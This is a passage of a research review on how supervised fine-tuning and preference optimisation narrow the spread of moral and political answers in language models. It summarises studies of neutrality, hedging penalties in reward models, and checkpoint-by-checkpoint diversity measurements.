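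GPT-4 classified most of the base model's ConflictingQA answers as yes or no, and most of the chat model's as presenting both sides. The chat model was also more consistent across samples, though five samples give only a rough measure of consistency. Lake and colleagues describe the change as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

The base model could already write in this balanced style. When the researchers put examples of assistant-like answers before the question, without retraining the model, its stances became more consistent. When they also supplied a short summary of the chat model's answer, the best of five base answers overlapped with that chat answer by 0.31 on ConflictingQA, compared with 0.36 between two of the chat model's answers. Chat training therefore seems mainly to change how often the model writes this way. Part of the shift may come from casting the model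 as an assistant, since one of the prompts told it to be socially responsible and allowed it to decline controversial topics.

The study covers models of up to 7 billion parameters and does not use a specifically moral set of questions. The wording of ConflictingQA's questions may also affect the results. Triedman and Shmatikov decided against using it because they thought its questions could strongly bias the answers.

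### What a balanced summary leaves out

It is harder to call the lost answers poor when the question is moral. If a base model answers the white-lie question with "No, lying is always wrong," GPT-4 might rate the answer as unhelpful because it is short and one-sided, and the analysis would then count a sincere moral view as low-quality content. GPT-4 is itself a chat model, so it may share the preference for balance that the study is trying to assess. The coverage result also comes from LIMA-OE, which mixes requests for information and advice and does not focus on moral controversies.

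Even a summary that covers every view can lose information about how much support each one has. Suppose a base model defends a white lie in four answers out of five, but defends reading a partner's diary in only one out of five. The chat model answers both questions with "some people think this is acceptable, while others think it is wrong". Both answers get full marks for coverage, but the reader can't tell that the base model usually defended the lie and rarely defended reading the diary. A summary could say that most people would object to reading the diary, but the coverage scores don't measure whether it does.

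van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, offers a partial test of whether chat models convey this weight. The study compared four chat models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and couples counselling.

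The table shows the "leave ratio", a measure of how far the wording favours ending the relationship. The second column covers 153 posts where at least 70 per cent of the substantive comments leaned towards leaving.

| Source of advice | All posts | Posts with strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
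| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

van Nuenen emphasises that the gap between people and models was widest where the forum was most certain, and interprets this as uniform caution. The figures suggest something milder. Every model favoured leaving more strongly on the clear cases, and each stayed at roughly the same fraction of the Reddit figure, about two thirds for Gemini and DeepSeek and about two fifths for the others. Some of the widening also follows from choosing posts whose comments favoured leaving, which raises the Reddit figure by design. The models seem to register how one-sided a case is but express it much more weakly.

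The models were cautious about recommending leaving even when they recognized harm. On the 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as harmful, their average leave ratio was 0.39, against 0.64 for the top comments. Asking the models to write like a commenter on the forum closed 38 per cent of the gap in recommendations to leave, so some of the caution is a default that a prompt can change. Reddit isn't a neutral standard, though, because its voting system rewards blunt advice. The study also didn't include base models, so it can't show that chat training caused the difference.

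Summaries may not cover every view. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,208 people in the United States about eight models' answers to 60 questions. They scored each answer by how many of the different viewpoints it represented, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

These scores are low partly because of what the benchmark measures. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the automated version estimates whether a single user would feel that the whole response represents their view. Someone who condemns all lying may not feel represented by an answer that gives that view one paragraph out of four, so an answer that takes a side can outscore one that lists every side. This may be why *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models with higher scores tended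 to be less politically neutral. The benchmark therefore shows that neutral answers often leave people feeling unrepresented, but not that the answers omit their views.

The views a model lists can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* broke people's free-form responses into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

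### Partisan and moral structure inside the model

If a chat model writes neutrally, it may have lost the distinctions between views or merely stopped expressing them. Tam investigated this by examining the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Earlier work had fed the chat version 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a simple classifier to predict each author's party from the activations at the 18th of the model's 32 layers. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier would rank them correctly about 93.5 per cent of the time. It also defines a direction in the space of activations, which gives any text a partisan score:

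$$s = h \cdot \hat{\omega}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{\omega}$ is the direction, with positive scores on the Republican side.

Tam calculated this score for the base and chat versions on 84 prompts about politics, history, science and everyday topics such as cooking a steak. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 for the base model (standard deviation 0.235) and from −0.011 to 0.388 for the chat model (standard deviation 0.07). The highest base score came from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the chat model's.

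The free-text answers narrowed similarly. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people". The chat model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and neutrally summarized the main arguments.

The fall from 0.235 to 0.07 is in variation between prompts, not between repeated answers to one prompt, so the base model might have defended abortion rights every time it was given the same prompt. Its varied scores are probably better evidence that it continues a text in whatever voice the opening suggests than that it is morally uncertain. When the prompt began "The ACLU fights for", the base model wrote "we", as if it were the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. The chat version described the organisation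 from outside. This change in voice could happen without any change in moral uncertainty.

Some of the compression may also reflect style. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of more interpretable features. The feature that contributed most to the chat model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts seemed to respond to formal writing with numbered points and cited sources. Five features that responded to partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden, were occasionally active in the base model but inactive in the chat model.

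Tam argues that training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without removing it. To test this, the study added the direction of a single feature to each model's activations as it wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model described them neutrally. However, earlier work had produced reversals of stance in the chat model by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. The structure can therefore still affect what the chat model writes, so "weakened" seems more accurate than "disconnected".

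The study also covers only one small model, whose developers repeatedly combined SFT, DPO and a step that selects the best of several sampled answers, so its results can't show which step produced the neutrality. SFT examples alone can teach a model to answer neutrally. The partisan direction comes from the chat version, and Tam accepts that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. The study is good evidence that the chat version represents party differences, but weaker evidence that it inherited them unchanged from the base model.

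Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by examining both versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a model's direction for care, for example, they averaged its activations over scenarios about care and subtracted the average over other scenarios. They then checked whether each direction distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern from other posts.

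All five directions did so in all seven base models, so these moral distinctions exist before chat training. The separation was sometimes weak; the researchers report that every case scored above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Chat training then strengthened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B and the sanctity direction in Mistral 7B, weakened all five in Qwen2.5 7B, and had little effect on Llama 3.1 70B.

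The researchers also pushed models along these directions and recorded their answers to a moral questionnaire. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B responded more than three times as strongly as the base version, while Qwen chat models responded two to four times less strongly than their base versions. In the other study, the same Llama chat model kept writing neutral prose when pushed. The difference between its prose and its questionnaire answers fits the idea that format determines how much of a model's leaning shows, although the two studies pushed the model in different ways.

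Neither study measures moral uncertainty directly. A direction for loyalty shows that the model can recognise when loyalty is at stake, but not how it would weigh loyalty against honesty or whether it is unsure.

### Why raters punish doubt but not balance

Balanced summaries seem to conflict with an earlier finding that preference training discourages hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, on questions about capital cities. On average, plain statements scored 4.03, statements expressing certainty (such as "I'm certain it's") scored 0.82, and statements expressing doubt (such as "I think it's") scored −1.86. If these scores behave like Bradley-Terry rewards, the gap between plain and doubtful statements implies that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7 per cent of the time.

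Human raters penalised doubt much less than the reward model did. Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets used to train that model and found markers of doubt in 4.47 per cent of preferred answers and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. The reward model may have amplified the raters' mild dislike of doubt, or it may have given the test answers low scores because they were short and unusual. They also compared three OpenAI models that they treated as the base, SFT and RLHF stages of GPT-3. The base and SFT models used markers of doubt more often than markers of certainty, and the RLHF model did the reverse.

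Newer measurements are consistent with this. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high or low confidence score to otherwise identical answers, and the reward models consistently preferred the high score. On a set of commonsense questions, models trained with RLHF or DPO also stated higher confidence than their SFT versions.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones, including the top model in a standard ranking. When they placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and added nothing to the wrong answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Removing one direction from the models' activations greatly reduced this penalty, while average accuracy on a broader benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent.

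All three studies mainly used questions with verifiable answers, where doubt about a correct answer is a minor fault. Chat models hedge differently on moral questions. "I'm not sure, but I think the lie was acceptable" expresses doubt about the speaker's own verdict. "Some philosophers hold that every lie is wrong, while others judge a lie by its consequences" makes two true statements about what people believe, with no marker of doubt. There is no obvious reason why a reward model that penalises "I'm not sure" would also penalise this summary. Raters who disagree about lying may also both accept the summary, so pooled preferences can favour it over either verdict.

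Length may help too. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the OpenAssistant model favoured longer answers, though several of the newer reward models penalised them.

A tentative verdict, such as "I lean towards thinking the lie was acceptable, perhaps 60 to 40", could score poorly both because it contains words of doubt and because it displeases raters who think the lie was wrong. Yet it would express moral uncertainty better than a balanced summary, because it shows how much weight each side gets. None of these three studies scored such answers, so this is a hypothesis. An easy test would be to give reward models a flat verdict, a tentative verdict and a balanced summary for the same dilemma, all of similar length.

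The penalty on expressing doubt doesn't apply to every kind of answer. In van Nuenen's comparison, the chat models used more tentative wording than Reddit commenters, often to soften a recommendation. Results from factual questions, such as those about capital cities, are therefore a poor guide to how a chat model gives personal advice.

### The neutrality that developers ask for

Some of this neutrality is deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced an earlier revision, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, "without promoting any particular agenda".

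That revision includes a section titled "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. The article also mentions examples in which ChatGPT helps someone start a tobacco company without raising ethical questions the user didn't ask about. thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists another heading from the document, "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

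Under these headings, a model should show something close to Overton pluralism by default and steerability on request, but it need not show distributional pluralism. By OpenAI's standard, then, a model has improved if it goes from giving varied verdicts on abortion to giving the same fair summary every time.

There is a reasonable case for balanced summaries, since one company's model may answer the same moral question for millions of people, and a consistent verdict could influence many of them in the same direction. The case is strongest for public controversies that deeply divide people. It is much weaker for the woman whose husband timed her shopping, because she had asked for advice about her own life and the top commenters saw little to balance.

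## Checkpoint studies: at which training stage the range of answers shrinks

Since at least 2022, researchers have disagreed about which training stage narrows a model's answers. That year, a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture reported on the forum LessWrong that an OpenAI model gave nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt, and blamed RLHF. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. Some of the fine-tuning examples were model outputs that raters had given top marks, so human preferences still influenced the model.

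Openly released pipelines allow a better test because researchers can download the checkpoint from the end of each training stage, give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample several answers to each prompt and measure how much they differ. The change between two consecutive checkpoints combines the effects of that stage's training method and its data. Only experiments that deliberately set the mixture of opinions in the training data can fully separate the two.

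### Variety of meaning in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. One was the base model, three came from the Think line and three from the Instruct line, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six had gone straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. For the reasoning models, they compared only the final answers.

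Their main measure converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares every pair of answers:

$$V = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, and the cosine is close to 1 when two answers have similar meanings. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the variety is 0.2.

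The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage. PRISM is a collection of prompts about values and controversial topics, written by people in 75 countries.

| After | Think, all tasks | Instruct, all tasks | Think, PRISM | Instruct, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% | 25% | 35% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | 22% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 22% | 22% |

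In the Think line, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, DPO removed another 4 per cent and reinforcement learning restored 4 per cent. In the Instruct line, the same stages removed 38, 23 and 5 per cent. A researcher who studied only Think would therefore conclude that SFT causes nearly all the loss, and would miss the large share that DPO causes in Instruct.

The figure of 38 per cent needs care, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety. This second round of SFT raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level, and from 25 to 35 per cent on PRISM, so supervised fine-tuning can evidently widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it.

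Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers for Think's SFT, whereas Instruct's came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. More sources should give a model a wider range of answers to imitate. This is plausible, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The Instruct data have no reasoning traces and include examples of software function calls. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had already collapsed.

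The models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 95 per cent of the base model's variety on PRISM and an average of 93 per cent over all tasks. On Alpaca's open-ended instructions, however, three of the six models, including the one trained on general prompts, lost between 44 and 51 per cent. The variety may have survived on PRISM because the training changed little there. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred these models' answers to the base model's in only 52 to 63 per cent of comparisons, against 94 per cent for the finished Think model and 91 per cent for Instruct.

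### Whether the lost variety was worth anything

A base model that gets half its arithmetic wrong will give varied answers partly because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate the loss of wrong answers from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all answers and across only the correct ones. On tasks where the correct answers also became more alike, the reduction in mistakes could not fully explain the loss of variety.

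The result depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one set of programming problems and less than 10 per cent on another. Lake and colleagues' argument that chat training mostly discards poor answers therefore holds only for some tasks.

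The same calculation isn't possible for PRISM, because a question about abortion has no answer key. The judge's strong preference for the finished models suggests that many of the base model's answers were poor, perhaps because they were off topic. Some of the 78 per cent loss on value questions must come from removing those answers, but the study can't measure how much.

### Similar text is not the same verdict

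Even a perfect quality filter would leave a problem, because an embedding records much more about an answer than its verdict. Suppose a model answers "Is it ever right to lie to a dying friend?" 16 times. Eight answers defend the lie and eight condemn it, but all are short essays that discuss honesty, kindness and trust in the same order, so their embeddings could be close together. A second model defends the lie all 16 times, but in a different form each time, such as a story, a list or a letter. The second model could easily score higher for variety, although its verdicts have zero entropy and the first model's have one bit.

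Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappear, but one comes closer to measuring stance. It uses a classifier that compares sentences from two answers and estimates whether one implies or contradicts the other. The score is 0 when the answers imply each other, 1 when they are neutral, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement.

On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The two finished models had lost the same share of their variety in meaning, but Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. The researchers can't tell whether Think was expressing several stances or was just incoherent. All three scores are close to 1, and the method may partly explain this. The classifier compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence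 of another, the second with the second, and so on. In long answers it will often compare sentences about different things, which would look neutral whatever verdicts the answers reached.

The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations. Suppressing Think's reasoning before it answered barely changed the variety of its answers on PRISM (0.102 against 0.091). Sampling all the models at a temperature of 0.6 did not create the gap either, because raising the base model's temperature to its recommended 1.0 increased its variety by only about a tenth, from 0.408 to 0.452.

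### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues trained the models themselves and measured their stances directly. They started with four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and saved copies throughout training. From PRISM they selected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. Each saved copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

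Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat's real conversations made it much more neutral about immigration, while the synthetic Alpaca instructions made it more supportive. On WildChat, the share of neutral answers was within the margin of error of its peak after about 9 per cent of the training steps. The researchers saved their first copy of the model at roughly that point, so it may have changed even sooner.

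The stances in the training data explain the direction of the shift. Among the WildChat conversations most similar to the test questions, 72 per cent were neutral, whereas in Alpaca 67 per cent were supportive. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the frequencies in its training text, so a model trained on WildChat should become more neutral even though nobody built the dataset to teach opinions. The datasets also differ about fivefold in size and contain different kinds of prompts, but neither difference would obviously favour neutral answers over supportive ones.

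The researchers examined 500 of WildChat's neutral conversations and found that 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent set out several sides. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to discuss contested topics. A model that learned from them could score as neutral while telling the user nothing about the disagreement, so it would hedge uniformly without showing Overton pluralism.

The study averages stance shares over the 50 questions on each topic, so the shares show which way a model moved but not how uncertain it was about any single question.

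### Preference optimisation with standard data

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues applied three kinds of preference optimisation to the same models: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, uses a reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO is similar to DPO but drops the comparison with the starting model and stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once it reaches a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no" drift in values when developers use standard datasets.

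Its own figures for UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, are less clear. The table shows how the shares of supportive and neutral answers changed. The share of opposed answers changed by at most 0.03 under PPO and SimPO, and rose by 0.06 to 0.10 under DPO.

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
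| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. SFT on WildChat had raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38. If the table describes the same small Llama model, as the paper's text implies, SimPO then lowered that share by 0.17, reversing nearly half of the increase. The neutral share fell in all nine cases, by between 0.05 and 0.24. In this experiment, the hedging came from SFT, and preference optimisation undid some of it.

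The effect on the spread depends on where the model started, which can be roughly estimated from the paper's other results. In a later experiment, the neutral share on abortion fell by 0.86 from the same starting point, so it must have been at least 0.86 initially. With a neutral share that high, moving a tenth of the answers to other stances widens the mixture. By similar reasoning, initial support on climate change was at least 0.40 and the neutral share at least 0.41. SimPO would then have raised support to at least 0.67, turning a nearly even mixture into a clear majority. So the same algorithm and data could widen the mixture on one topic and narrow it on another.

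Still, the shifts were mostly smaller than those from SFT, and the researchers offer a good explanation. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style. As the theory of reward training predicts, training does not change the odds between two verdicts that earn equal rewards, however strongly it favors a particular style.

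### Preference data with a real disagreement

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data in which the stances did differ. They had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts from the two standard datasets, one supporting a position on the topic and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was.

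DPO now had a large effect, moving the same starting model to almost opposite answers depending only on how each pair was labelled. On immigration, the small Llama model trained on WildChat became more supportive by 0.53 when the data favoured support, and more opposed by 0.46 when the data favoured opposition. On abortion, where at least 86 per cent of its answers had been neutral, support rose by 0.84 with the first set of labels and opposition by 0.90 with the second.

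This is the clearest demonstration that preference optimisation can remove a spread of answers altogether, but it is an extreme case. Every pair favoured the same side, as if all the raters agreed, and DPO's loss on unanimous pairs keeps falling as the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow. Ordinary preference data on moral questions would contain some pairs that favoured each side.

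PPO left the Llama model's views on immigration almost unchanged, and SimPO raised support by only 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and they found larger shifts when they weakened that penalty. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, and Kruzhilov found in experiments with DPO that the learning rate affects how far a model moves. The ranking of the algorithms was also inconsistent, since for another model PPO increased opposition to action on climate change by 0.42 and DPO by only 0.11. The study therefore gives stronger support for the conclusion that the contrast in the data matters than for any conclusion about which algorithm narrows the range of answers most.

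### Trolley problems before and after DPO

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for forced choices. It used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide which of two groups to save. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. The model explained its reasoning before choosing. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist (about outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and half deontological (about rules and duties, such as treating everyone equally).

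Four of the models had public checkpoints after both SFT and DPO. The reasons score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. In dilemmas with groups of unequal size, the lives score is 1 if the model always saves the larger group and 0 if it never does.

| Model | Reasons, SFT | Reasons, DPO | Lives, SFT | Lives, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
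| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the fourth model, OLMo 2 32B, the reasons score fell from 0.26 to 0.15. After DPO, the three larger models gave more rule-based reasons and the smallest gave fewer, while all four became more likely to save the larger group. Giving more rule-based reasons is compatible with saving the larger group, since a model can save five people over one because every life counts equally, which the researchers classify as a deontological reason.

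These shifts are modest, and they concern the direction of the choices, not their spread. Tülu's lives score of 0.80 could mean that it picked the larger group about 80 per cent of the time on every dilemma, or that it always gave the same answer to a given dilemma and chose the smaller group in a fifth of them. Samway and colleagues drew only three answers per dilemma from these checkpoints, too few to distinguish the two. They also retried whenever a model refused or ignored the required format, so the test would not detect an increase in refusals. The test also left out base checkpoints, so it can't show whether SFT had already narrowed the choices far more.

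### OLMo 2 and the chat template

A four-stage study of the earlier OLMo 2 model does include the base. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten short answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter version after pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured variety by how predictable the answers make one another. A separate base model processes the ten answers in sequence, and if they repeat themselves, the last one becomes easy to predict. The score is

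$$D = C \times a_{10}$$

where $a_{10}$ is how surprising the tenth answer remains after the other nine, in bits per byte of text, and $C$ is a factor that is small for incoherent text. Without $C$, a model that wrote random characters would look extremely varied.

On 150 general prompts from a standard evaluation set, the scores were 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 at the end. SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall. On 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, SFT accounts for 63 per cent and DPO for 32. (For the first set, the paper prints a p-value of 1.0 for the drop at DPO while calling the drop significant. The printed value is probably an error, because the drop is two thirds of a standard deviation across 150 prompts.)

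The drop at SFT may come partly from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Khoriaty and colleagues used the template for the later checkpoints but gave the base model the bare prompt, so their comparison doesn't separate the template's effect from that of training.

The template could account for much of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that attributes a collapse in variety to the template. In that work, the same tuned model gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts when the format was minimal, and raising the sampling temperature did not make up for the lost variety. Perhaps this is because fine-tuning examples always appear inside the template's markers, so the model learns to give narrow assistant answers when the markers are present. Some of the base model's range may still be available without them.

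Suppressing Think's reasoning doesn't test whether the chat template causes the narrowing. Variety doesn't return when the model answers at once, but the question is still formatted as a user's message to an assistant. A cleaner comparison would run every checkpoint with and without the template. If the SFT checkpoint recovered most of its variety on bare prompts, it would be more accurate to say that SFT taught the model when to narrow its answers than that it destroyed their range. The difference hardly matters to users, since chat products always apply a template.

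### Why the studies point to different stages

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring each stage's loss as a share of the base model's variety, which tends to make the earlier stage look worse. If SFT halves a model's variety and DPO then halves what is left, SFT has removed 50 per cent of the base model's variety and DPO only 25, although both cut it by the same proportion. Measured against the variety left before DPO, DPO removed about 37 per cent in Olmo 3's Instruct line and 11 per cent in its Think line. The Instruct figure is close to the 38 per cent difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint.

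Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap between 37 and 11 per cent mostly to the state in which each model entered DPO. Think's answers had already converged, so DPO had little variety left to remove, and the preferred and rejected answers probably both resembled what the model would write anyway. Instruct still had a range of answers for DPO to cut. A developer could therefore shift the loss of variety from one stage to another by changing the earlier data, without necessarily changing the final result. Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's variety, and with 22 per cent on PRISM.

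What each stage's data contain matters at least as much as the order of the stages. SFT trains a model on complete answers, so it also learns their stance, which is how training on WildChat produced neutrality by accident. Preference data teach a stance only if the preferred answers differ in stance from the rejected ones, and in the public datasets they mostly don't. Most of Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs match a larger model's answer with a very small model's. These answers probably differ much more in quality than in moral verdict, so a small effect from DPO is unsurprising. By 2026, forum discussion had also shifted towards SFT as the explanation. Bhatia and colleagues cite a post that reports a similar pattern for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

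Commercial assistants may be different. If a company tells its raters to prefer neutral answers on political questions, its preference pairs will contain the contrast in stance that UltraFeedback lacks. The synthetic experiment suggests that preference optimisation could then move a model almost completely to one kind of answer. So SFT may well be the main cause of narrowing in open models, while preference optimisation causes more of it in closed ones. Outsiders can't check this without the companies' preference data.

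The same training stage can also affect models from one developer differently. In the SimBench comparison with human survey answers, SFT worsened the match for both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. DPO then reversed most of that loss in the 13-billion version but added to it in the 7-billion version.

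## Controlled training experiments with known mixtures of opinion

Researchers can separate the effect of a training method from that of its data by controlling what share of the examples takes each side. Bhatia and colleagues studied the two extremes, in which every preference pair favours the same side. In 2026, two teams studied mixtures in between, with examples split 60/40 or some raters contradicting the others.

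### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had asked models in 2023. They compared two groups of Americans at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of each set and tested on the other half. They made 25 reworded versions of every training question, so the party training data contained 2,500 examples.

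Each example is labeled with one group's most common answer. A question on which Democrats split 55/45 is labeled the same way as one on which they split 95/5, so the data contain disagreement between groups but not within them.

Each dataset came in eleven versions, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. In SFT, this was the share of examples that had the Democratic answer. In DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the share was the percentage of pairs in which the Democratic answer was preferred. In GRPO, each time a question came up, the training program picked a group at random, using the share as the probability of picking Democrats, and rewarded any of the model's eight sampled answers that matched that group.

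The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. Every stage before the last used a 50/50 mixture. Before fine-tuning, the base models chose the first option on about 95 per cent or more of the questions, so the experiments compare each trained model's answers with its training data instead of with the base model's answers.

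### How a majority grows

To see which side a model takes, Liu and colleagues record its most probable answer to each question. If $n_1$ answers match the Democratic majority and $n_2$ match the Republican one, the agreement score for a Democratic share $p$ in the data is

$$A(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score measures how much more the model favours the majority party than its training data do. It is $A(p) - p$ when Democrats supply most of the examples and $p - A(p)$ when Republicans do. After SFT on data that were 60 per cent Democratic, Llama 3.1 had an agreement score of 0.72. It gave the Democratic answer to roughly 72 of the 100 training questions, an amplification of 12 points. On data that were 40 per cent Democratic, it scored 0.26, an amplification of 14 points towards the Republicans.

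The table shows amplification averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The average excludes the 0, 50 and 100 per cent mixtures, so it cannot exceed 25 points. The table also shows the answer confidence of models trained on evenly divided data. Confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the answer's entropy to its maximum possible entropy, and the last column gives the split that would produce the same confidence on a question with two options.

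| Training | Average amplification (points) | Range over nine settings | Confidence after 50/50 data | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | below 0.25 | more even than 79/21 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | about 0.7 | 95/5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | about 0.5 | 89/11 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | nearly 0.8 | 97/3 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | over 0.9 | beyond 98/2 |

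Amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training path. It was weakest when GRPO came last in the training path. It persisted across three random seeds and when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the SFT data.

On questions the researchers kept out of training, the models still leaned towards whichever group had supplied more examples, but in 43 of the 45 combinations the lean was smaller than the imbalance in the data. On questions used in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance.

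The scores may also overstate how much the models learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, most models' leans reversed too, so a model trained mainly on Democratic answers moved towards Republican ones. It had apparently learned to pair a question with a number, such as 2, and kept giving that number when it labelled a different answer. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, much more for models trained with DPO or GRPO than for those trained with SFT alone. The experiments are still good tests of how each method treats divided labels, but they are weaker evidence about political values.

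### Balanced overall, certain on every question

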